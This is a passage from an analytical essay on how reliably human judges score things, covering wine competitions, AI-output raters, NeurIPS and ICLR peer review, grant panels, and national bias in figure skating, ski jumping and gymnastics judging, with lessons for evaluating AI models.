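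When experts scored the same red wines twice, two-thirds gave scores that were significantly related, but only half did so for whites. Combining three experts' scores made the results more consistent for reds, while the improvement for whites was less clear. Gawel and Godden concluded that Australian competitions were right to use small teams of judges.

They suggested that experts were more consistent about reds because color gave them a cue. Color does tend to go with flavor in red wine, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake. But a judge who gave darker wines higher scores would be very consistent, and so would a team of such judges. A person rating AI answers who always prefers the longer one would also pass a hidden-replicate test.

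### Can organizers pick out the consistent judges?

If some judges are much more consistent than others, a competition could try to keep only the consistent ones. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, proposed a minimum weighted kappa of 0.7 between a judge's repeated scores. Weighted kappa counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in either his State Fair study or the Australian one would have qualified.

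A judge can also pass a consistency test by giving every wine the same score. Cao and Stokes (2010), in *Evaluation of Wine Judge Performance through Three Characteristics*, therefore described judges by bias, discrimination and variation. Roughly, these are how generous a judge is, how well the judge tells wines apart and how much the judge's scores fluctuate. The distinction is useful because an organizer can subtract a constant bias from a judge's scores but can't recover differences that the judge can't taste. Most of the Australian experts could tell the wines apart, and their consistency did not come from using a narrow range of scores.

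Hodgson and Cao (2014), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, designed a formal test of judges' consistency. The organizer decides how close a judge's repeated awards to the same wine must be to count as similar, and the test calculates the judge's chance of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many who failed had vast professional experience, which suggests that experience is a poor substitute for testing judges directly.

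But one good test result is also weak evidence that a judge is consistent. Hodgson hoped to use the most consistent 10% of State Fair judges as mentors for the rest. He told Storr that when he checked their results the following year, they couldn't maintain their performance, and some had fallen to the middle of the group. Luck alone would produce this pattern. If 70 equally skilled judges each had a 10% chance of an excellent result, about seven would get one each year, and usually no more than one of those seven would get another the next year. Storr gives no year-by-year figures, so there may still be small, real differences between judges.

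Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, tried a method that needs no replicates, comparing the ratings of 54 judges who had scored 2,811 wines in a commercial competition with those of their fellow judges. Most correlations were strong and positive, but he could not distinguish the ratings of about 10% of judges from random numbers. The method uses much more data than a few hidden glasses would provide. However, it can make a judge with unusual taste look incompetent, since someone who reliably prefers a style that the others dislike will also match them poorly. Before dropping such a judge or giving their scores less weight, an organizer should check whether the judge scores the same wine consistently.

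### Was the test fair to the judges?

Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's contest, called the conclusion that everything is chance "hogwash". Other objectors accepted Hodgson's data but blamed the judges he tested. The wine site wineanorak argued that many competitions lack good enough tasters, and pointed out that people pass the blind-tasting exams for Master of Wine. Those exams show that skill exists, but identifying a wine's origin and style is a different task from giving its quality the same score twice. Very experienced judges also failed Hodgson and Cao's test, which is another reason to doubt that poor recruitment explains everything. Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that contest judges have too little training in sensory perception to give repeatable scores. If she is right, such training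 might make judges more consistent even though experience has not.

Atkin, a co-chairman of the International Wine Challenge, a competitor to the American contests, defends good competitions in *In search of wine expertise*. The Challenge's teams of judges taste some wines as many as seven times, and Atkin says the best producers regularly come out on top. Their regular success is some evidence that the medals track quality. But repeated tasting compensates for inconsistent judges, so the Challenge's methods support Hodgson's finding about individuals more than they contradict it.

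Fatigue and order are more serious problems for the experiment. A judge might taste one glass while still fresh, another just after a very sweet wine and the third at the end of a long flight, so three glasses from one bottle are not quite the same item. Bodington's 2023 review adds that air and temperature can change the wine while it waits, and cites a 2009 experiment in which a wine's place in the sequence influenced knowledgeable tasters more than novices. Hidden replicates therefore measure the judge and the setting together, and probably make judges look less capable than they would be in a quieter setting.

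A winery, though, receives its medal under competition conditions, so from its point of view a score that depends on the previous glass is still an error. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the cause is fatigue, shorter flights may help more than better judges. If every judge tastes the wines in the same order, they will share order effects. Giving each judge a different random order turns much of that shared error into individual error, which a larger panel can reduce. Evaluators can easily do the same with AI outputs.

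### Repeating items in AI evaluations

Memory is a bigger problem with text than with wine, because a rater may recognize an answer and repeat the earlier verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoided this by showing each pair of answers in reverse order to a different person, and concluded that human evaluators struggle to keep consistent preferences. But this design can't separate a rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters. To do that, the same rater would have to judge each pair twice, with a long enough delay to forget the answers.

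*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the wine experiments. Its participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer used personal information about them and the other did not. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same answer 68% of the time. They were not trained raters, but they were judging which answer they would rather receive, which they knew at least as well as anyone else.

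A repeat rate of 68% can occur when only 20% of votes are wrong, not 32%. Leaving ties aside, suppose a rater votes for the answer they really prefer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two votes on the same pair will then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Even an AI judge that always picked the answer these raters really prefer would match only 80% of their votes, so it would appear 80% accurate.

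When participants had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases, compared with 17 of 29 for "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their preference-predicting model only on the strong preferences. With so few repeats, chance could explain the difference between these rates. Dropping weak preferences also removes the close calls, which are likely to matter most in a comparison of two good models.

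A test of this size also wouldn't identify the best raters. Participants repeated an average of seven or eight comparisons each. If every rater's true repeat rate were 68%, about 5% would match all of eight earlier choices, and about 7% would match three or fewer, which is below the average of four expected from coin flips. An evaluator who kept the first group and dismissed the second would be selecting raters by luck, as Hodgson may have done with his mentors.

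Raters can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient standard, since two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but random raters would be very unlikely to meet it on every repeat. Yet agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for form. Raters probably disagreed about meaning more because they had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning than because they were careless, so it would be better to try a clearer definition before replacing them.

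## How many reviewers does it take to rank papers and grant proposals?

In scientific peer review every rater is an expert, but experts apply different criteria. One reviewer may care most about originality and another about rigor, and each must combine both into one overall score. Conferences have tested how often a second group of experts would reach a different decision, and several researchers have calculated how many reviewers a grant proposal needs. Their answers range from four to almost 40,000, mainly because they set different targets.

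### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the program of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, with at least three reviewers per paper in each. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

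| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They assigned each of 882 papers twice the usual number of reviewers, split the reviewers at random into two committees, and told neither committee about the other. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, and that one committee would have rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

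The disagreement rate fell from 26% to 23% only because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. Without them, the rate is 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. Two committees that each accepted 26% of papers at random would disagree on about 39%, so kappa is only about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.31 for 2021.

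If one committee rejected a paper in 2021, the other had only a 15% chance of accepting it. Because most papers are rejected, random decisions would also produce more agreement on rejections than on acceptances, with a similar gap between the two, so this result doesn't show that reviewers recognize bad papers more easily than good ones. The same caution applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, in which pairs of grant reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones.

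The committees agreed even less on the very best papers. They selected 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists. Random choice would have produced about one. Accepting more papers would not have helped much. Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated that at an acceptance rate of 34%, one committee would still have rejected 43% of the papers the other accepted.

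When the two committees disagreed on a paper, the chairs then showed their senior members what the other committee had written, and received comments on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% preferred the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Reviewers can settle that kind of disagreement by sharing the evidence, but not a disagreement over how much originality should count.

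### How much of a score is opinion?

Cortes and Lawrence later divided the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 from the quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 from differences in strictness, and 1.27 from each reviewer's individual view of a paper. After correcting for strictness, they attributed half of the variation in scores to opinions that other reviewers did not share. They call this half subjective, but it may also include carelessness. They could not separate carelessness from taste because, unlike Hodgson's wine judges, the reviewers never unknowingly scored the same submission twice.

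They considered this result consistent with the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' average scores. But an average of three reviewers' scores should be more reliable than one reviewer's score. If single-rater reliability were 0.50 and errors were independent, the Spearman-Brown formula would predict a correlation of 0.75 between committees. A correlation of 0.55 implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.29. At that level, a paper needs ten reviewers to reach a panel reliability of 0.8. Perhaps the reviewers on a committee influenced each other, which would make them agree more than independent reviewers do.

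They also checked whether the scores predicted citations over the next seven years. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. The difference in correlations is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range lowers any correlation. Citations also measure attention as much as quality. Still, one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

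Cortes and Lawrence did not want committees to become more consistent by making worse decisions. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Since some errors are inevitable, Cortes and Lawrence preferred errors that vary between committees to errors that always exclude the same kind of paper. They suggested that reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, and that the program committee decide how to weigh them. An evaluator of AI models could likewise have raters score qualities such as accuracy and tone separately, then set the weights itself so that they don't depend on which raters are on the panel.

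### Reliability also depends on the papers

According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), only the two NeurIPS experiments directly measure what a second committee would decide. Newer figures come from statistical models of published scores. Huang estimated that two committees at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true rate may be higher, because the same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the actual figure was 26.6%.

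Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used the scores reviewers gave before discussion to estimate the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper. Their estimate fell from 0.27 for ICLR 2023 to 0.19 for ICLR 2027. In their simulation, new reviewers would have accepted 56% of the papers accepted in 2023 but only 47% of those accepted in 2027, compared with 32% under random selection. Like Huang, who used scores from after discussion, they found no trend in those scores.

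The early part of this decline came from papers' scores moving closer together, not from careless reviewing. From 2023 to 2025, the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, as fewer papers got clearly high scores and more gathered around the cut-off. The variance among reviewers of the same paper fell by only about a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05. The same raters can therefore become less reliable when the items they rate become more alike. This is likely to happen in AI evaluation too, as the leading models get closer in quality.

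At these correlations, a panel reliability of 0.8 would have required 11 reviewers per paper in 2023 and 17 in 2027. ICLR 2027 had received about three reviews per paper by early November 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a review takes three hours, so that first round would have taken 188 working years. Seventeen reviews for each of the 40,458 papers would take more than 1,000 working years.

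A smaller increase would achieve little. Going back to the previous year's 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 50 more working years of reviewing. In the simulation, it would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

### Why the grant studies disagree

Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, asked how many reviewers would give a proposal's average score a chosen margin of error. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then scored proposals from 1 to 5. If scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of σ, and the average should fall within L points of its true value 95% of the time, the number of reviewers is

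n = (1.96σ / L)²

With σ = 1, a margin of one point requires four reviewers, a margin of 0.1 requires 384, and a margin of 0.01 requires 38,416. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many reviewers. Kaplan and colleagues considered a margin as small as 0.01 because NIH calculated averages to two decimal places and, they argued, relied on differences that small near the funding cut-off.

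The standard deviation in this calculation came from undergraduates who rated proposals for short films. Scientists might agree more, but halving the standard deviation would still require almost 10,000 reviewers. The main problem is the goal of separating two proposals whose true averages differ by 0.01. Reviewers consider such proposals almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one does very little harm. The calculation is a good reason to ignore the second decimal place rather than hire thousands of reviewers.

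In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues instead chose a target for reliability. They used reviews in which 412 scientists each scored three of 48 proposals for R01 grants, NIH's main type of research grant. The scientists didn't discuss the proposals, and each proposal received about 26 reviews. For overall impact, three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it took twelve to reach 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues considered a reasonable minimum. These figures imply a single-rater reliability of about 0.08, so reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers.

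The result partly reflects the choice of proposals. NIH eventually funded all 48, half of them after revision, so the sample contained few really weak ones. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration in which restricting the range of quality often reduces estimated reliability to zero, even when reviewers can sort the full range adequately. Other funders have found higher reliability. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for average ratings at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund.

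The reviewers in Forscher's study agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they could count publications and earlier grants. That would make their scores more reliable without making the scores a better measure of the proposed research.

Snell (2015) recommended five reviewers in *Menage a Quoi?*. He took 100 applications for Canadian postdoctoral fellowships, each with nine independent scores, and drew from those scores 10,000 times to simulate panels of 1 to 21 reviewers. He then measured how well each panel's funding decisions matched those of the same panel with one more reviewer. With four or five reviewers, agreement (kappa) was at least 0.61, and adding more reviewers brought only small gains.

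This target is much easier to meet than agreement with a new panel, because the two panels share all but one of their scores. If scores were pure noise and half of the applications received funding, a panel of four and the same panel with a fifth member would still agree with a kappa of about 0.70. Snell's study therefore shows when adding a reviewer stops changing many decisions, but not that five reviewers make the right decisions or that another five would agree with them.

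The targets are easier to compare under one set of assumptions. With Kaplan's standard deviation of one point and Forscher's single-rater reliability, k independent reviewers have a panel reliability of k/(k + 12):

| Reviewers | Margin of error (points) | Panel reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±1.13 | 0.20 |
| 5 | ±0.88 | 0.29 |
| 12 | ±0.57 | 0.50 |
| 48 | ±0.28 | 0.80 |
| 384 | ±0.10 | 0.97 |
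| 38,416 | ±0.01 | 0.9997 |

Most of the disagreement between the studies about panel size comes from their different goals, since almost any size is right for some goal. An evaluator should first decide which mistakes matter, because screening out bad answers takes far fewer raters than putting good ones in exact order.

Choosing reviewers differently probably wouldn't reduce the number needed by much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Most of the factors they examined, including experience, expertise and similarity between reviewers, had only a small association with disagreement.

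### Why reviewers should score before they talk

Discussion looks like a cheaper way to get agreement. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this with 42 experienced NIH reviewers in four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 applications. Three members of a panel scored each application in advance, from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better half of its applications, and members scored them again. Krippendorff's alpha changed in opposite directions within and between panels:

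| Agreement (alpha) | Assigned reviewers, before | Assigned reviewers, after | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

One application had average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 in three panels before discussion, and 2.0, 2.7 and 5.0 afterwards.

Video recordings show how scores converged. In one meeting, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns for such a good score, and all three changed to 5. More scores changed in panels with more challenges of this kind, but four panels are too few to establish that the challenges caused the changes.

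The increase in disagreement between panels is also uncertain, because it is based on 12 applications and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But other studies also give little reason to think that discussion makes a second panel more likely to agree. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Pier and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability.

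Agreement among reviewers can rise without any gain in reliability. For example, three independent reviewers with a single-rater reliability of 0.25 have a panel reliability of 0.5. If they talk and all adopt their average score, they agree perfectly, but the panel's score and its reliability stay the same. If they instead all adopt the most persuasive member's score, they still agree perfectly, but reliability falls to 0.25 because the other two opinions no longer count.

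Arbuzov and colleagues found a similar risk in conference reviewing. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers talked. When the researchers simulated such score changes without new information about the papers, agreement rose but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real replies contain information, so the actual discussions may have had a better effect on selection than the simulated ones.

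For these reasons, raters should record their scores before they see anyone else's, and an evaluator should calculate reliability from those first scores. Discussion is still useful for facts that raters can check, such as an error in a proof or a wrong dose in an AI's medical answer. Raters could share such evidence and then revise their scores privately, giving a reason for each change. Hiding reviewers' identities from each other during discussion may help a little. A randomized trial with 632 papers, reported by the Peer Review Congress, found small differences in favor of doing so.

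### Score bands and lotteries

Review scores are poor at predicting which grant proposals near the funding cut-off will be more successful. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* discusses an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants that linked better review scores to more citations and patents. A reanalysis found that the link held only for the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, scores distinguished more successful from less successful projects with an AUC of 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The funding cut-off usually lies between the top 10% and the top 20%.

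Funders can treat proposals with similar scores as equal and choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or the balance between fields. Snell found that chance mattered most for applications in the middle of the ranking, and suggested identifying the clear successes and failures early so that later review can concentrate on the rest. The number of clear cases depends on the budget. When only 5% or 15% of applications could be funded, no application was almost certain to succeed.

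Funders should create such bands after reviewers have scored, rather than give reviewers a coarser scale. ICLR 2027 reduced its rating scale from six levels to four. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues with about three reviews per paper, 21% of papers had an average score exactly at the cut-off. They estimated that the change of scale alone reduced the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by about two percentage points.

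In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, and a random draw decides among the rest or among those near the cut-off. Forscher and colleagues suggested a draw among all methodologically sound proposals. In 2022, Rachel Heyard and colleagues described a way for the Swiss National Science Foundation to combine a statistical ranking with a lottery. Such a ranking can give each proposal a range of plausible ranks, and proposals whose range includes the cut-off enter the draw.

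A lottery doesn't make decisions more repeatable, since a second draw would choose different winners, but it saves reviewers' time and doesn't reject the same kind of unusual proposal every year. It lowers the quality of the funded proposals only slightly if scores within the band are nearly uninformative, but more if the band is so wide that reviewers could have told the proposals apart. The case for lotteries is based mainly on simulations and the weakness of scores near the cut-off, rather than on what lottery-funded projects have achieved.

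Arbuzov and colleagues prefer to collect more judgments and spend less time on each. Under their proposal, twenty people give a quick independent opinion of every paper that passes a basic check, and only the leading papers get full reviews. They estimate that this would take 87 working years for ICLR 2027, less than half the time spent on its actual first round. An evaluator of AI models could likewise use quick ratings to find which models are closely matched and save careful review for those. If two models still can't be separated, the developer can choose between them on price or speed instead of by lottery.

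## Which judging reforms in sport reduced bias, and which did not?

In figure skating, gymnastics and ski jumping, trained judges often score athletes from their own country. Unlike most wine judges and peer reviewers, they have an obvious stake in the result, like an employee who rates an employer's AI model. Sport therefore has to deal with partisan bias as well as noise and differences in taste. The most successful rules removed part of the score from the judges' control or stopped judges from scoring their compatriots. Hiding the judges' marks brought no visible benefit.

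### The 2002 scandal and majority rule

At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, five of the nine judges put a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said her national federation had pressed her to vote for the Russians in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dance, but she later retracted this. The International Olympic Committee gave the Canadians a gold medal too. Four years earlier, a fellow judge had taped the Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov announcing in advance how he would rank the skaters.

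Under the rules of the time, judges gave two marks of up to 6.0, for technical merit and artistic impression, but these only determined each judge's ranking of the skaters. A skater's place depended on the median of the judges' rankings or, from 1998, on majority votes between skaters in adjacent places. A pair that five of nine judges ranked first would win even if the other four ranked it last.

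Majority rule ignores how strongly judges prefer one pair. Suppose five judges prefer pair A by 0.1 points and four prefer pair B by 0.5. A wins the majority vote, but B's average is higher by (4 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.1)/9, or 0.17 points. If the average decided the result, the five would each need to put A ahead by more than 0.4 points for A to win, which would make them easier to spot. But under majority rule, four biased judges can't outvote five honest ones, however extreme their marks.

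### What the skating union changed

The International Skating Union (ISU) responded with five reforms:

| Reform | First season | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous marks | 2002–03 | Stop federations and vote-trading partners from checking how a judge voted |
| Random draw of the judges who count | 2002–03 | Make it harder for a coalition to be sure of the result |
| Larger panels | 2002–03 | Reduce each judge's influence |
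| Itemised scoring | 2003–04 | Leave judges less room to fix the order of skaters |
| Trimmed mean instead of majority rule | 2003–04 | Limit the effect of one extreme mark |

Under itemised scoring, a separate technical panel identifies each jump, spin and other element, and each element has a fixed base value. When the system began, judges marked how well the skater performed each element on a scale from −3 to +3. They also marked as many as five broader qualities, such as skating skills and interpretation, from 0 to 10. The system started at Grand Prix events and spread to all others a season later.

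The ISU has since reversed some of these reforms. Panels at major championships went from nine judges to 14, then to 12, and in 2008–09 back to nine to save money. A proposal to end anonymity failed in 2014 despite winning a majority of votes, according to Around the Rings' *ISU upholds election changes* (2021). Members abolished anonymity two years later, as IFS Magazine's *Jan Dijkema* reports. Under the current rules, a panel has at most nine judges. All their marks go into the calculation, which drops the highest and lowest for each element or quality and averages the rest.

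### The advantage of a judge from home

The economist Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, compared the scores that the same skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel. His model was

score = b × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + skater's usual level + leniency of the round + error

The number b is the compatriot advantage. It includes both the compatriot's own favoritism and any help from other judges. Because the method needs only the panel's average, it works even when the individual marks are anonymous. These are his estimates after allowing for skaters who compete in or near their home country:

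| Period | Events | Advantage in points | Standard error | Advantage in standard deviations between skaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reforms, 2000–02 | 16 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Anonymous marks, old scoring, 2002–04 | 23 | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Anonymous marks, new scoring, 2003–09 | 107 | 0.612 | 0.215 | 0.051 |

The last column can be compared across the old and new systems, which use different points scales. The advantage rose by about 20% after the ISU hid the marks and stayed at the higher level under the new scoring.

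This is weak evidence that anonymity made bias worse. The increase of 0.011 points between the first two periods has a standard error of about 0.055 if the two estimates are independent, so the true advantage could have disappeared or more than tripled. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* noted that the rise was not statistically significant but still said in its subtitle that the reforms had increased favoritism. The evidence that favoritism survived the reforms is much stronger, because the estimate for 2003–09 is nearly three times its standard error.

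How much a compatriot judge helps a competitor is less clear. Science News cites an earlier estimate by Zitzewitz that having one was worth about two places at the 2002 Olympics. The estimate of 0.043 standard deviations for 2000–02 corresponds to only about a fifth of a place in a field of 16, though even that is enough to change the winner of a very close contest.

Skaters did not earn higher base values when a compatriot was judging, which suggests that the compatriot's presence didn't make them skate better. A stronger objection is that judges may honestly prefer their own country's style of skating, but this doesn't explain why the other judges' marks also changed. The study also can't show which marks were correct, because a compatriot's marks might offset an unfair prejudice against the skater.

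### Vote trading in skating and compensation in ski jumping

In an earlier study (2006), Zitzewitz used the public marks from before 2002 to separate a judge's bias toward compatriots from the other judges' reaction. Skating judges rated their compatriots higher than the other judges did, by 0.45 times the usual standard deviation of marks for one performance. When a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the other judges also gave higher marks, which accounted for 70% to 75% of the skater's total advantage.

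Ski jumping judges favored their compatriots too. But *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) explains that the other four judges lowered their marks very slightly when this happened, which left the athlete no better off. A later study described by Science Norway still found individual bias, with judges from one country favoring compatriots by 0.22 points. The marks for a single jump typically have a standard deviation of 0.3.

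The higher marks from other skating judges could reflect a deal, but some of those judges may have deferred to a colleague. Zitzewitz also found that skaters in 2003–09 scored higher when compatriots were on the panels of other disciplines at the same event. Each other discipline with a compatriot on its panel added 0.09 points to the part of the score that judges control, compared with 0.39 for a compatriot on the skater's own panel. Deals like the one alleged in 2002 would produce this pattern, and deference within a panel can't easily explain it.

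Vote trading also limits what a larger panel can achieve. In the 2006 estimates, the compatriot's bonus was about three times the bonus from each other judge. If each of the others adds one unit, a panel of eight raises the average score by (3 + 7)/8, or 1.25 units. A panel of eleven raises it by (3 + 10)/11, or 1.18 units, only 5% less. If only the compatriot gave a bonus, the larger panel would cut the advantage by 27%.

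Larger panels also include more countries. The share of skaters with a compatriot on the panel rose from 53% to 69% after the scandal. Under the new scoring, the advantage of having a compatriot judge was 1.49 points with fewer than 12 judges and 0.26 with exactly 12. This is weak evidence that larger panels reduce bias, because both figures are imprecise and the panels worked at different kinds of events.

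### Separating reforms that came together

Anonymity, the random draw and larger panels all began in the same season, just after a scandal drew worldwide attention to skating judges, so comparing the seasons before and after can't isolate how each reform affected the judges' behavior. Anonymity might have reduced vote trading while weaker outside scrutiny increased plain favoritism, and publicity from the scandal might have restrained both. Zitzewitz's figures show only the net result. Itemised scoring and the trimmed mean were also introduced together.

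The direct effect of the random draw can still be calculated. The ISU had twelve judges mark each performance, and a computer randomly chose nine of them to count. If we ignore trimming and assume that the judges' errors are independent with variance s², the average of all twelve marks has an error variance of s²/12. Drawing nine at random adds s²/9 × (1 − 9/12), or s²/36. The total is s²/9, the same as for a panel of nine judges, so the three extra judges did not improve precision.

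The random draw meant that a coalition could no longer be sure which of its members' scores would count. It did not reduce the coalition's average influence, though, because it was just as likely to remove an honest judge as a corrupt one. It also changed results: at the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medalists in pairs would have swapped places if all the judges' scores had counted. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* describes the same problem in its headline.

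The effect of itemised scoring can also be partly isolated, because only some items involve judges. In 2003–09, having a judge from the competitor's own country on the panel added 0.16 points for the execution of elements and 0.32 for the broader qualities, but only 0.02 to base values, with a standard error of 0.12. There was also no sign of an advantage in deductions for falls and other obvious faults. Having a compatriot lead the technical panel made no significant difference.

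The overall advantage did not fall by much, even though base values and deductions now account for about half of the variation in total scores, because the advantage in the remaining items was at least as large as before the reforms. Measured in standard deviations between skaters, it rose from 0.028 for technical merit to 0.060 for execution, and from 0.057 for artistic impression to 0.062 for the broader qualities. Separate items help when each has a fixed definition, but splitting a subjective mark into five does not make it less biased. Someone evaluating an AI model can expect more protection from bias by asking raters whether an answer gives the correct dose than by asking them for separate marks for warmth, tone and style.

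The differences between disciplines fit this explanation. The advantage was largest, at 0.82 points, in ice dance, where scores depend less on jumps and more on impressions. It was not detectable among men, whose programs rely heavily on jumps.

### Can a sport drop too many extreme marks?

Zitzewitz's 2006 study concluded that ski jumping, and especially skating, went too far in dropping the highest and lowest marks, even though doing so seems like a defense against biased judges.

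One reason is that most extreme marks come from unbiased judges. Suppose nine judges make independent, normally distributed errors, and one of them favors a compatriot by the average 0.45 standard deviations. That judge will give the highest mark only about 20% of the time, compared with 11% for an unbiased judge. In the other 80% of cases, dropping the highest mark removes an unbiased judge's mark and keeps the biased one.

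The other reason is that limiting each judge's influence changes the judges' incentives. The old skating rule limited it most, since a median uses only the middle of the judges' rankings. A judge acting alone, however biased, could rarely help a compatriot and so had more reason to look for partners. Zitzewitz argues that protecting against a minority can therefore encourage manipulation by a majority.

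Research on gymnastics led to the opposite advice. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, recommended dropping more of the extreme marks in all-around finals, in which gymnasts compete on every apparatus, or even using the median. Following their advice, the gymnastics federation's technical coordinator proposed dropping the two highest and two lowest marks in artistic gymnastics, so that only the middle three would count. Heiniger and Mercier also opposed larger panels for all-around finals, because more judges would mean more who share a nationality with a finalist, possibly less skilled judges, and more opportunities to trade votes.

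These recommendations address different threats. Dropping more marks protects against a few extreme judges who act alone, and Heiniger and Mercier found some whose national bias was two to three times the normal judging error. Dropping marks does little against a coalition large enough to control the middle marks. Heiniger and Mercier had not tested gymnastics for vote trading, so their advice is sound only if such coalitions are rare in the sport.

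### Who appoints the judges

National federations choose the judges in skating, whereas the international federation chose the Olympic judges in ski jumping. Zitzewitz found that skating federations tended to select the judges who had been most biased, while the international ski federation selected those who had been least biased. He concluded that judges responded to these incentives. Ski jumping judges showed less favoritism at minor competitions, apparently to protect their chances of being chosen for the Olympics, while skating judges showed more.

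Officials described the same pressure to BuzzFeed News, and the former American skater Tim Gerber said that a federation can replace a judge whose marks it dislikes. The ISU replied that it monitors judging closely and can penalize judges who mark skaters too generously. After the 2002 scandal it had considered choosing judges itself, but it left the choice to the federations. Hersh, in *Feckless ISU members vote to keep allowing indefensible judging conflict of interest*, reports that in 2018 members removed from the agenda, without discussion, a proposal to bar federation presidents from judging major events.

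The case for central appointment relies on a comparison of two sports that differ in many other ways. Later data also fit the incentive explanation less well. In 2003–09, the total compatriot advantage in skating was 1.06 points at major championships and indistinguishable from zero at junior events, although this measure includes help from other judges, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Still, there seems to be little reason for any sport to let organizations that want a particular winner choose the judges. The same applies to AI developers who recruit the raters for a comparison with their competitors.

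A more direct remedy in gymnastics is to keep judges from scoring athletes of their own nationality. In the single-apparatus finals that Heiniger and Mercier examined, only 4 of 740 performances had a judge of the gymnast's nationality. One of those four gymnasts gained 0.267 points from the judge but still finished last. All-around finals need too many judges to avoid every such pairing, and 330 of 1,990 performances had a judge of the gymnast's nationality.

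Removing those marks would have changed the order of gymnasts in 42% of the all-around finals, including one podium. Removing any judge's marks would probably have changed some rankings, because many gymnasts have nearly equal scores. A comparison with the effect of removing randomly chosen judges' marks would have shown how many of the changes were due to nationality.

### What statistical monitoring detects

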